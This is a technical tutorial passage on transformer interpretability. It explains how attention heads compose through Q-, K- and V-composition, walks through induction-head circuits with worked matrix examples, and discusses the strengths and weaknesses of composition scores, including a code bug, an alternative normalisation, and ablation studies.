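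If a layer-0 head always attends to the start token, it writes the same vector at every position. In a later head's keys, this vector acts like a key bias and has no effect on attention. In the queries, it acts like a query bias and can change where the head attends. In the values, it adds a constant to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one. These effects can't be determined from the weight products alone, which don't show that the vector is the same everywhere.

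These cases show that two definitions of composition differ. Under the subspace definition, two heads compose if the later head can read what the earlier one wrote, which can be checked from the weights without running the model. Nanda reserves "composition" for the part of a component's input that matters and that the component actually uses, which can't be checked without running the model. He calls the concept somewhat fuzzy, since every component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs.

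Researchers measured the gap for a related kind of weight in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP and multiplied out the weights that connect its parts through the residual stream. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight affected the model's predictions about a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN", and its effect was harmful. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of these multiplied-out weights raised the loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) by only 0.01. Some large weights were informative, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones pointed to sensible next tokens. The experiment studied individual weights, not pairs of heads, but heads also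 communicate through a narrow stream, so a large product of their matrices could likewise include connections that the model never uses.

### Measuring virtual heads by freezing attention patterns

Elhage and colleagues saw no significant V-composition between individual heads in their two-layer model, but the small effects of 144 virtual heads could still add up. They couldn't set the virtual heads to zero directly, because a virtual head's output appears only as part of a real layer-1 head's output when the model runs. Computing every path separately would be very slow, and the time needed would grow exponentially with the number of layers.

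Their solution was to run the model several times with the same attention patterns, adding longer paths each time. For a two-layer model, the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention patterns of all the heads.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced on the heads. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
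3. Run it with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2 to the stream and saving the newly computed ones. The step 2 outputs came from embeddings alone, so the logits now include the direct path and the 24 single-head paths. Record the loss.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The layer-1 heads computed these from a stream that included layer 0's output, so the logits now include the 144 virtual heads as well and match those of the original model. Record the loss.

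The fall in loss from step 2 to step 3 comes from the single-head paths, and the fall from step 3 to step 4, which was small in this model, comes from the virtual heads. The researchers concluded that studies of two-layer attention-only models should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in layer 1.

This is stronger evidence than the absence of large V-composition between pairs of heads, because it measures the effect of all the virtual heads on predictions. It is still an average, so it could hide virtual heads that help on rare passages, or some that help while others do harm. The published steps also freeze only the attention patterns, not the LayerNorm divisor, which changes when paths are missing, so the differences in loss may not be due to the paths alone. The result does not extend to every model of this size, as later work found substantial V-composition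 in another two-layer model.

It also bears on a suggestion in the same article. The researchers often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads might already supply any useful information about that earlier token. If they do, that information can't have helped this model much.

The result does not measure Q- or K-composition, because the frozen patterns come from a normal run, in which layer 0's output had already shaped layer 1's queries and keys. The layer-1 outputs that reach the logits in step 3 were saved in step 2, when the heads could read only embeddings but still attended where layer 0's output had directed them. An induction head, for example, needs K-composition to find the right position, but the procedure counts its contribution as a single-head path. Measuring Q- or K-composition requires letting the patterns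 change, for instance by recomputing them with layer 0's output missing from the queries or the keys. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of their algorithm could do this.

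## How a previous-token head and an induction head work together

In a text of the form "A B … A", an induction head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. It does this for any tokens A and B, including pairs that never occur together in the training data. It finds B through K-composition with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to work through the mechanism.

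### The sequence A B C A

Let the vocabulary be A, B and C, and let the residual stream have six dimensions. The first three record the current token and the last three the previous token. The embedding fills only the first three, so A starts as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). In the matrices below, I is the 3-by-3 identity matrix and 0 is a 3-by-3 block of zeros.

The layer-0 head attends to the position just before and copies the first group into the second:

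W_OV^1 = [0 0; I 0]

On the text A B C A, it writes "previous token A" at B, "previous token B" at C and "previous token C" at the last A. Suppose for now that it writes nothing at the first position. The layer-1 head then matches the query's current token to the key's previous token, with strength 5:

W_QK^2 = [0 5I; 0 0]

| | First A | B | C | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-token dimensions | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
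| Previous-token dimensions | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention score from the last A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight from the last A | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The attention weight on B's position is e^5 / (e^5 + 3), or 0.98. To make the layer-1 head copy B, let W_OV^2 = [4I 0; 0 0], and let the unembedding turn the current-token dimensions into logits. The head then adds 3.92 to the logit of B. The direct path adds 1 to the logit of A, because A is the current token, so the head needs a factor larger than 1 to outweigh it. The final logits are about 1.05 for A, 3.92 for B and 0.03 for C, so the model gives B a probability of 0.93.

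The layer-1 head attends to B's position because the token before it is A, and then copies B. It computes the key at that position using only the previous token (A) and the value using only the current token (B).

The same information is in the weight products. The K-composition product is W_QK^2 W_OV^1 = [5I 0; 0 0]. Extended to tokens, it is a table with 5 wherever the destination token equals the token the earlier head attended to, and 0 elsewhere. The Q- and V-composition products are both zero, so this pair's composition score, which measures the size of such products, is positive only for K-composition. Without the layer-0 head's output, all four attention scores would be 0, so the layer-1 head would spread its attention evenly and the model would predict A, the most common token so far.

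The assumption about the first position matters because a head there can only attend to itself, so a real previous-token head would write "previous token A" at the first A. The scores from the last A would then be 5, 5, 0 and 0, and B would get just under half the attention. A start token before the first A solves this, provided the layer-0 head copies nothing from it. If the start token scores 3 against every query, B still gets 0.87 of the attention from the last A. The start token gets 0.87 of the attention from C, which has no earlier copy. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found also attend to the start token and do nothing when the current token has not occurred before.

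The example also assumes that the layer-0 head can find the previous position. With sine-wave position vectors, it can do this using a rotation. Suppose two coordinates hold (cos ωn, sin ωn) at position n. Moving forward one position rotates this vector by the angle ω, and a rotation is a matrix, so W_QK can include it. If W_QK rotates the destination's vector back by one step, the attention score from i to j is cos(ω(i − 1 − j)), which is largest at j = i − 1. A single wave repeats, so other positions would eventually score as highly, but a sum over several frequencies has one clear peak at the previous position.

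### Why one layer is not enough

At layer 0, the residual stream at B's position contains only B's embedding and position. A layer-0 head's attention score from the last A to B can therefore depend on the two tokens and their positions, but not on which token came before B. The head gives B the same score in "A B C C A", where the correct next token is B, and in "C B A C A", where it is C.

This argument covers only a single score. In Shlegeris's four-string language, competition between scores lets a one-layer model do things that no single score can, so a cleverer one-layer solution might exist. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that any such solution must grow with the length of the text. They define the task as outputting the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token.

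Their proof turns the task into a game. Alice has k bits, f_1 to f_k. Bob has a number i between 1 and k and must name Alice's i-th bit after receiving one message from her. If this is to work every time, the message needs at least k bits. Now let the two of them build the text

e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

where Bob sets e_i to "?" and all the other e's to 0. The correct induction answer at the end is f_i, the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and Alice's and Bob's tokens contribute to it in separate sums. For each head, Alice has to send only the average of her values and their total weight. The length of her message is therefore proportional to the number of heads times their dimensions times the bits per number, and this has to be at least proportional to k. A two-layer model, by contrast, needs only a fixed number of heads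 and dimensions, with a precision that grows as the logarithm of the text's length.

The theorem allows any position scheme and any function after the attention layer, but it does not rule out a one-layer model of the usual size. Twelve heads of 64 dimensions at 16 bits per number could carry about 12,000 bits, whereas a text of 8,192 tokens corresponds to only about 4,100. For models of this size, the case against one layer therefore depends on what training produces.

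In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues trained models with one to six layers, and induction heads never formed in the one-layer models. They also measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss), at the same time as induction heads formed. The one-layer models never developed much in-context learning.

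To find out what the one-layer models lacked, the researchers gave them "smeared" keys. Each head got one extra trainable number α, which mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0, the key at B comes entirely from A, while the value still comes from B. A single head can then do everything the pair does in the worked example. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than they did without it.

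The experiment is good evidence that the first layer mainly serves to put information about the previous token into the keys. If one-layer models had failed because they lacked depth or parameters in general, adding one parameter per head should not have helped them. As Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment is weaker evidence about larger models, which may use other mechanisms besides this minimal one.

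### Evidence in trained two-layer models

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, one layer-0 head attended mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. Several layer-1 heads K-composed with it. When the model was run on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, these layer-1 heads often attended to earlier copies of the token about to come next, for instance inside "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into pieces.

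To test whether this is induction, the researchers drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Ordinary text isn't enough for this test, because a copying head in a one-layer model also uses statistics from training to attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Those statistics don't help on random tokens, yet the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. Olsson and colleagues later used this test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token after the earlier copy and raises its logit.

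The random-token test measures behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the heads work the way the worked example does. To test that, Elhage and colleagues examined the weights. The K-composition term, W_E^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 W_E, should give high scores to matching tokens, and the OV table, W_U W_OV^2 W_E, should copy. They applied the eigenvalue statistic for copying heads to both. In the worked example, both tables are positive multiples of the identity, so both score 1. When they plotted the two scores for the trained model, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are strongly positive.

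The researchers had picked these heads for their large K-composition, and were now judging them partly by the K-composition term. They argued that this wasn't circular, because a large term doesn't have to be positive. The worked example shows this. If −5I replaces 5I in W_QK^2, the term is exactly as large, but its eigenvalues are all −5, the statistic is −1, and the head avoids the position it should attend to. If the head instead matches A with B, B with C and C with A, all with strength 5, the size is again the same and the statistic is 0. Large K-composition also doesn't imply anything about the OV circuit, which turned out positive too.

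Olah later reported that, because of a bug, the code behind the K-composition plot had multiplied the matrices in the wrong order. It therefore measured how much a layer-1 head builds its queries from the subspace that the earlier head writes to. This matches induction more closely than the general measure the researchers had intended. But the code still measured only size, which is the same for a matrix and its negative, so the answer to the circularity worry holds.

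Positive eigenvalues in the K-composition term mean that the later head attends to positions where the earlier head attended to a token matching the current one. To establish the whole mechanism, one also has to check the earlier head's QK circuit, which determines whether that head attends to the previous position.

Ablations provide another kind of evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. For most other heads, however, removal raised the in-context learning score. They suggest this happens because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from earlier copies. The score is therefore not a pure measure of induction, but this effect can't explain why removing induction heads lowered it.

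The two kinds of head also appear together in training. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a two-layer model with nine heads per layer, trained on a synthetic task that requires finding a match and copying what follows it. The loss dropped at about step 200, when the layer-0 heads became previous-token heads and the layer-1 heads became induction heads. This would be expected if neither kind is much use on this task without the other. Because the task is built around copying, the result can't show how often the same circuit is useful on ordinary text.

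### Pointer arithmetic, the second algorithm

A model can also find B using positions. In this case, the earlier head is a duplicate-token head, which attends from the last A to the first A and copies its position. The later head uses this position in its query, moves it forward by one and attends to the token there. This is Q-composition because the earlier head wrote its output at the destination. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls it pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of calculating with the memory addresses of data.

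On A B C A, suppose that each position is a quarter turn from the last:

p_1 = (0, 1), p_2 = (−1, 0), p_3 = (0, −1), p_4 = (1, 0)

The duplicate-token head writes p_1 at the last A. The later head's W_QK rotates p_1 by a quarter turn to get p_2, then takes the dot product of p_2 with the position vector at each source, again with strength 5. The scores are 0, 5, 0 and −5, so B's position gets 0.99 of the attention. The OV circuit then copies B as before. A longer text needs more frequencies, because position vectors spaced a quarter turn apart repeat every four positions.

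The duplicate-token head needs a positional part that lowers the score of its own position, in addition to the part that matches tokens. The last A matches itself as well as the first A, so a head that only matched tokens would give both positions the same score.

| | First algorithm | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | previous-token head | duplicate-token head |
| Where it writes | at B | at the last A |
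| What it copies from the first A | the token | the position |
| Composition with the later head | K | Q |

The second algorithm only works if the earlier head can copy a position. It can therefore work in models that add learned or sine-wave position vectors to the residual stream, such as GPT-2, which uses learned ones, but not in Anthropic's or ARENA's models. Rotary embeddings, which are common in recent models, rotate the queries and keys and also add no position information to the stream. Nanda points out that such a model could in theory compute absolute positions, because each position can attend only to earlier ones. For example, a head that attends evenly to everything puts 1/n of its attention on the start token at position n, and could write this number to the stream.

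The first algorithm needs only a head that can attend to the previous position, so models can use it under all of these schemes. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, so a student who searches that model only for K-composition with previous-token heads could miss induction circuits. Nanda observes that models with learned position vectors in the residual stream form induction heads less easily, and guesses that having two possible solutions weakens the training signal towards each.

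The eigenvalue test also fails to detect pointer arithmetic. Multiplying out the Q-composition term between position vectors gives a matrix with a row for each position the earlier head might have copied and a column for each source position. Its largest entries are one step off the diagonal, where the source comes just after the copied position. In the four-position example, the nonzero eigenvalues are 10i and −10i, so the test statistic is 0 even though the circuit works almost perfectly. Students should look for the shifted diagonal instead.

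Q-composition can also contribute to induction that matches tokens. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. The model can't build the query at a hidden position from the token's own embedding, because it doesn't receive that token as input. A layer-0 head copies the neighbouring token both to the hidden position and to the position of the likely answer, and the induction head matches the two copies. In six models, this joint Q- and K-composition term added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and every other term stayed below 2.4. The first algorithm needs only K-composition because an ordinary language model receives the token it is matching as input.

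### Matching several earlier tokens

Matching a single token is often not enough to predict the next one well. Suppose a text contains "on the mat", then "by the door", and then "on the". The minimal circuit matches both earlier copies of "the" and divides its attention equally between "mat" and "door". A head that also compared the token before "the" would attend more to "mat".

Matching two tokens of context takes one more layer-0 head. The previous-token head writes "the" at "mat" and "on" at the last "the". A second head, which attends two tokens back, writes "on" at "mat". The induction head can then compare the query's current token with the key's previous token, and the query's previous token with the token two before the key. If the first match adds 5 to the attention score and the second adds 2, "mat" scores 7 and "door" scores 5, so "mat" gets 88% of the attention they share. The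 second comparison uses both Q- and K-composition, because layer-0 heads supply both of the tokens it compares.

Elhage and colleagues called the circuit with one previous-token head the minimal way to build an induction head, and mentioned that other two-layer models match tokens further back. Their own model does too. In the correction that reported the bug, Olah wrote that two of the model's induction heads also rely on a layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens. K-composition with the previous-token head remained as important as before, and Olah wrote that the additional composition fit the article's description of more complex induction heads.

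Two layers are enough for much longer matches if the first layer has enough heads. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives explicit weights for a model in which k layer-0 heads copy the last k tokens and a single layer-1 head compares them all. Each additional match multiplies the attention weight by a constant. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a two-layer attention-only model with only one head per layer can't match four or more earlier tokens.

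*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of a trained induction head the minimal circuit explains, using a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 is the model's previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are its induction heads. In path patching, the paths that are important under a hypothesis still receive the original text, while all other paths receive a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is complete, this should not make the predictions better or worse. A result of 100% means that the loss stays the same on every token, and 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

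The minimal hypothesis was that the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token embedding at their own position, and their keys only on head 0.0. It explained 28.2%. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a similar result from *causal scrubbing*, a related method, in what appears to be the same model. The minimal circuit restored 35% of the loss that the model incurred when its induction heads ran on the wrong text.

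| Paths left intact | Path patching | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| minimal circuit | 28.2% | 35% |
| the same tokens, through any layer-0 head | 48.6% | 62% |
| up to three recent tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% | 76% |

The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable. Path patching counted every change in loss on ordinary text, whether up or down. The causal scrubbing figures use the average loss, in which increases and decreases can cancel, and cover only tokens where induction tends to help. The second column is higher for both reasons.

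The first improvement in each column comes from the same algorithm with an additional signal to match. Many layer-0 heads attend partly to their own position and so write a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads learned to use these copies along with the embedding, so a student who analyzes the weights by multiplying only W_E^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 W_E leaves out part of the signal that the later head matches. The second improvement comes from matching several tokens, and a window of three tokens was the smallest that captured most of the benefit.

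Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that much of what the path-patching test left unexplained came from another behaviour of head 1.5, which they call parroting. The head also attends to earlier tokens of kinds that tend to recur and copies them, regardless of which tokens came before them. For example, in an article about a jazz musician, their hypothesis did worse than the full model at predicting another "Newport" once the name had already appeared. Allowing the keys of head 1.5 to use the token at their own position raised the explained share to 73.5%. Head 1.5 therefore does more than induction, although it meets the random-token definition of an induction head.

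The previous-token head, head 0.0, doesn't always attend to the previous token either. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". At a full stop, it attends to the current token more than usual. Causal scrubbing restored 91% of the loss when head 0.0 and the layer-0 heads that attend to copies of the current token kept their real attention patterns. It restored 86% under a more specific hypothesis, which took head 0.0's attention pattern from a different text and, in the queries, treated the heads that attend to copies as if they attended only to the current token. Adding a simple rule for when head 0.0 departs from its usual pattern raised this to 89%.

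## What a composition score measures

An analyst who knows which heads are the previous-token head and the induction head can multiply their matrices to see how the circuit works. Finding the two heads is harder, because even a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs to check, with three products per pair and about 590,000 entries per product. Elhage and colleagues reduced each product to one number, the composition score.

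The score uses the Frobenius norm ‖M‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in M. With superscript 1 for the earlier head and 2 for the later one, the three scores are:

Q-composition: ‖(W_QK^2)^T W_OV^1‖ / (‖W_QK^2‖ ‖W_OV^1‖)

K-composition: ‖W_QK^2 W_OV^1‖ / (‖W_QK^2‖ ‖W_OV^1‖)

V-composition: ‖W_OV^2 W_OV^1‖ / (‖W_OV^2‖ ‖W_OV^1‖)

The first formula transposes W_QK because Q-composition concerns what the earlier head wrote at the destination. In an attention score x_i^T W_QK x_j, the destination vector x_i is on the left of W_QK and the source vector x_j is on the right, so W_QK must be transposed for W_OV^1 to multiply the destination side. A student who forgets the transpose, which is easy to do, computes the K score twice.

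The norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, so all three scores lie between 0 and 1.

### The score of the A B C A circuit

In the worked example on the text A B C A, the previous-token head has W_OV^1 = [0 0; I 0] and the induction head has W_QK^2 = [0 5I; 0 0], where I is the 3-by-3 identity matrix. The norm of I is √3, so the two heads' norms are √3 and 5√3. Their product is [5I 0; 0 0], with norm 5√3. The K score is therefore

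5√3 / (5√3 × √3) = 1/√3 = 0.577

The other two products are zero, so the Q and V scores are 0. The scores correctly indicate K-composition alone. But the K score is only 0.577, even though the later head's keys use everything the earlier head writes.

The circuit scores below 1 because it carries three separate pieces of information, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each head's norm contributes a factor of √3 to the denominator, giving √3 × √3 = 3 (the factor of 5 cancels), while the norm of the product contributes only one √3 to the numerator. A perfect circuit for a single piece of information would score 1. The more pieces a pair of heads communicates, the lower its highest possible score, at least when all the pieces have equal strength.

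### The scale for heads of real size

Splitting each matrix into channels helps show what counts as a high score in GPT-2 small. A channel takes the component of its input along one direction, multiplies it by a positive number called a singular value, and writes the result along another direction. The input directions of a matrix's channels are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. Every matrix can be split this way, and W_QK and W_OV in GPT-2 small have at most 64 channels each. A matrix's squared Frobenius norm is the sum of its squared singular values.

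Let the earlier head's W_OV have singular values t_j, and the later head's matrix s_i. Then

‖W_QK^2 W_OV^1‖² = Σ_i Σ_j s_i² t_j² cos² θ_ij

where θ_ij is the angle between the direction that channel j writes and the direction that channel i reads.

Suppose first that the two heads have nothing to do with each other, and their directions are random. The squares of a unit vector's 768 coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so cos² θ_ij is 1/768 on average. The double sum becomes (Σ s_i²)(Σ t_j²) / 768, and dividing by the norms leaves a score of about

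1/√768 = 0.036

This number doesn't depend on the singular values or on how many channels the heads have. For heads with 64 equal singular values, the scores of random pairs typically differ from it by about 1%.

Now suppose that the later head reads exactly the 64-dimensional space that the earlier head writes to, and that each head's singular values are all equal. One can then choose the channels so that each of the 64 written directions coincides with one of the directions read. The double sum has 64 nonzero terms, each equal to s² t², while the squared norms are 64 s² and 64 t². The score is

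√64 / 64 = 1/√64 = 0.125

So a perfect match between two such heads scores only about three and a half times the chance level. The score can be higher only if a few large singular values dominate both heads. If each head had just one channel and the two channels coincided, the score would be 1.

The scale also changes from model to model. ARENA's model has the same width and head size as GPT-2 small, so the two models' scores are comparable. In attn-only-2l, which is 512 wide, the chance score is 0.044. In a model 64 wide, it is 0.125, which equals the score of a perfect match in the calculation above.

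### Why researchers subtract a random baseline

Two matrices filled with random numbers would get a raw score of 0.036, so that score alone is not evidence of even weak communication between heads. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In their diagrams, zero means as much composition as chance would produce, and most pairs of heads scored well below zero.

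A pair of heads that scores below chance can still communicate. Suppose the later head reads n of the 64 directions that the earlier head writes, and is at right angles to the rest. If the singular values are equal, the score is √n / 64. In one example of a virtual attention head, the later head reserved four of its dimensions for the earlier head's output. That pair would score 0.031, below the random baseline, even though those four dimensions work perfectly. A pair needs six shared directions to score above the baseline, because random heads overlap slightly in every direction and the score adds up these overlaps.

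The baseline also assumes that heads use all parts of the residual stream equally, which trained heads don't. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings in wide models mostly use a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. If two heads both worked in random directions within the same 200 dimensions, they would score 1/√200 = 0.071, twice the baseline. This would look like composition, but any other such pair would score the same. Comparing a pair with other pairs in the same model is a useful second check, since any model-wide pattern would affect them too.

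### A working circuit with a low score

The score's main weakness is that its denominator includes everything the earlier head writes, even if the later head never reads it. To see how much this matters, we can add a seventh dimension to the stream in the A B C A circuit and have the previous-token head also write 10 there whenever it attends to A. No other part of the model reads this dimension.

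The later head's attention scores from the last A are still 0, 5, 0 and 0, and B still gets 0.98 of the attention. (The example has no LayerNorm, so the large new number doesn't shrink the others.) The product W_QK^2 W_OV^1 still has norm 5√3. But the norm of W_OV^1 has risen from √3 to √103, so the K score falls from 0.577 to

1/√103 = 0.099

The chance baseline for a composition score in a seven-dimensional residual stream is 1/√7, or 0.38. A student who subtracts this baseline would get −0.28 and conclude that the two heads interact less than random heads would, even though one provides all the information the other needs to find B.

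In a trained model, only a small part of a head's output could easily matter to a given later head, because many later heads and the unembedding read the same residual stream. For example, if some other component mainly uses a previous-token head's output, the part that matters to an induction head could be small.

A circuit can also stop working without any change in its composition score. If we multiply the induction head's W_QK by 0.001, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the score stays at 0.577. But the attention score at B's position falls from 5 to 0.005, so B gets 0.251 of the attention and each of the other three positions gets 0.250. A composition score measures how well two heads' directions line up, not how strongly one head affects the other. It also doesn't distinguish a head that attends to matching tokens from one that attends away from them, as the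 eigenvalue test showed.

A third problem is that the score depends on the units of the stream. Rotating the stream doesn't change a Frobenius norm, but stretching it does. If we measure the last coordinate of the seven-dimensional example in units a hundred times larger, the head writes 0.1 there instead of 10. Nothing reads this coordinate, so no other matrix has to change. The model does exactly what it did before, but the K score rises from 0.099 to 0.576. Yamagiwa and colleagues make the general objection that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads leaves their product unchanged but usually changes the separate norms, and so the score.

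TransformerLens can simplify a model's weights when it loads them, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this substantially changes composition scores. Two students using the same model and formula can therefore get different scores if they load the model with different options, so they should at least record which options they used.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried the score on attn-only-2l. They paired each of the two layer-0 heads that attend most to the previous token with the layer-1 head that has the strongest induction behaviour. One pair had a large K score and the other a small one, while many unrelated pairs also scored fairly high. Their own measure, the projection kernel, which ignores singular values, picked out both pairs. But they chose the heads by their behaviour, and a head can attend to the previous token without contributing much to this induction head, so the small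 K score may be either a miss or correct.

### Turner and Strand's tighter normalisation

Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a different denominator. The product of the two norms is an upper limit on the norm of the product, but most pairs of heads can't reach it, however well their directions match. With 64 equal singular values, for example, the most they can reach is an eighth of it. If we sort each head's singular values from largest to smallest, a tighter limit is

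‖W_QK^2 W_OV^1‖ ≤ √(Σ_i s_i² t_i²)

Turner and Strand divide by the right-hand side, so their score reaches 1 when the earlier head's strongest output channel feeds the later head's strongest input channel, the second strongest output feeds the second strongest input, and so on. The table compares the two scores for heads the size of those in GPT-2 small.

| Pair of heads | Original score | Turner and Strand's score |
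|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 0 |
| 64 equal channels, random directions | 0.036 | 0.289 |
| 64 equal channels, perfect match | 0.125 | 1 |
| One channel each, random directions | about 0.036 | about 0.036 |
| One channel each, perfect match | 1 | 1 |

The new denominator makes the maximum score 1 for every pair, whereas the original maximum varies. However, the chance score, which was the same for every pair, now ranges from 0.036 to 0.289 in these examples, so a student who uses the new denominator has to compute a separate baseline for each pair. The new score is also slower to compute because its denominator requires singular values, while the original requires only the squares of the matrix entries.

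The change makes it easier to compare pairs whose singular values are spread out differently, but it doesn't solve the problem of unread output. In the A B C A circuit, Turner and Strand's K score falls from 1 to √(3/103) ≈ 0.17 when the earlier head starts to write in the seventh dimension. Both scores fall by the same factor of 5.9 because the new denominator still includes the size of the unread output.

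### The bug in the 2021 diagram

The bug in Elhage and colleagues' composition diagram came from a library they had written for fast calculations with low-rank matrices.

The library used a shortcut called cyclic reordering, which moves a matrix from the front of a product to the back. This preserves the trace (the sum of the diagonal) and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. If A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0], then AB is zero, while BA is [0 1; 0 0]. Both products have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, but their norms are 0 and 1. Olah suggested that whoever wrote the code may have carried the rule for eigenvalues over to singular values.

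Written out in full, the numerator of the K score should have been

‖(W_Q^2)^T W_K^2 W_O^1 W_V^1‖

One of the two reorderings that the library computed was

‖W_K^2 W_O^1 W_V^1 (W_Q^2)^T‖

The first two matrices in this product correctly compare what the earlier head writes with what the later head reads for its keys. The last two make an extra comparison between what the earlier head reads for its values and what the later head reads for its queries. Olah describes the shared subspace as the one the earlier head moves data into, but W_V^1 determines the subspace it moves data out of. An induction head matches on both comparisons because it compares the current token with a token that the previous-token head has moved. In the A B C A circuit, the correct and reordered products both have norm 5√3.

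Other kinds of composition can fail the extra test. Suppose the later head attends to a source position when the token before it matches the token before the destination. In the six-dimensional example, its matrix is W_QK^2 = [0 0; 0 5I]. It reads the previous-token head's output on both sides, so its Q and K scores are both 0.577. The faulty code would have given 0 for both, because the previous-token head takes its values from the current-token dimensions and the later head doesn't use those dimensions for its queries or keys.

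The corrected diagram mainly adds composition between two of the induction heads and the layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens. The original text reported significant composition with only one layer-0 head and described most other heads as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams. In Olah's words, there is "more attention head composition going on in that model than it seemed".

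The bug also affected the Q and V scores, so the original diagram was poor evidence that the model had no significant V-composition. The experiment with frozen attention patterns used no composition scores, so the bug didn't affect it.

There is a correct way to save time. The squared norm of M is the trace of M^T M, and traces do allow cyclic reordering. If C = W_K^2 W_O^1, the squared numerator of the K score is

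trace of (W_V^1 (W_V^1)^T) C^T (W_Q^2 (W_Q^2)^T) C

Every factor here is a 64-by-64 matrix. A student can compare the result with the slow calculation for one pair of heads. This check would also have exposed the original bug.

### Substantial V-composition in a model trained on images

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, measured composition by ablation instead. They trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences built from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence has two images, each followed by its label, then a third image of the same character as one of the first two. The model has to predict the third image's label, so the correct answer for "A 0 B 1 A" is 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model can't memorise each character's label and has to look it up in the sequence.

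The models were 64 wide, with eight heads per layer, LayerNorm and rotary position embeddings. The standard setup had 50 characters, five labels and 78,400 training sequences, and the trained model got 99.99% of those sequences right. Guessing between the two labels in the sequence would give 50% accuracy, and guessing among all five would give 20%.

To test for V-composition, Singh and colleagues used a pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the model and saved the attention patterns of the layer-1 heads, then ran it again with layer 0's outputs removed and the saved patterns forced on layer 1. The layer-1 heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, and only their values lacked layer 0's contribution. Accuracy fell to 55%.

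The ablation also removes layer 0's direct effect on the logits, which could have caused the drop in accuracy instead. Singh and colleagues ruled this out with another run that kept layer 1's patterns and values and removed only the direct effect. Accuracy was still 99.98%. The layer-1 heads' values must therefore depend on layer 0, which is V-composition.

The reverse experiment kept the values fixed and let the attention patterns change. Both tests were also repeated on two groups of layer-0 heads: heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to the previous token, and the other five, which don't.

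| Layer-0 heads removed | Accuracy with layer 1's patterns kept | Accuracy with layer 1's values kept |
|---|---|---|
| all eight | 55% | 11% |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| the other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads affect where the layer-1 heads attend but contribute little of use to their values, while the other five do the reverse. A student who knows the standard induction circuit would expect the effect of the previous-token heads but not that of the other five, since in that circuit the value comes straight from the embedding of the token to be copied. Singh and colleagues suspect that the other heads make copying easier to learn. When they forced every layer-0 head to attend to the previous token throughout training, the model learned much more slowly.

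As in Adhikari's experiment, the drops in accuracy are a poor measure of how much each kind of composition matters. Singh and colleagues took the fall to 11% as a sign that the effect on attention matters more, but 11% is worse than guessing among the five labels, so the ablation must often push the model towards a wrong answer. Also, when the attention patterns were kept, removing five heads lowered accuracy more than removing all eight. The previous-token heads' outputs seem to interfere with the values once the other heads' outputs are gone. The experiment clearly shows that V-composition is present, but doesn't establish how large it is.

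The result means that a student can't assume a two-layer attention-only model uses only K-composition. It doesn't contradict the small effect of virtual heads in Anthropic's model, which was much wider and learned to predict ordinary text.

### Should students trust scores or ablations?

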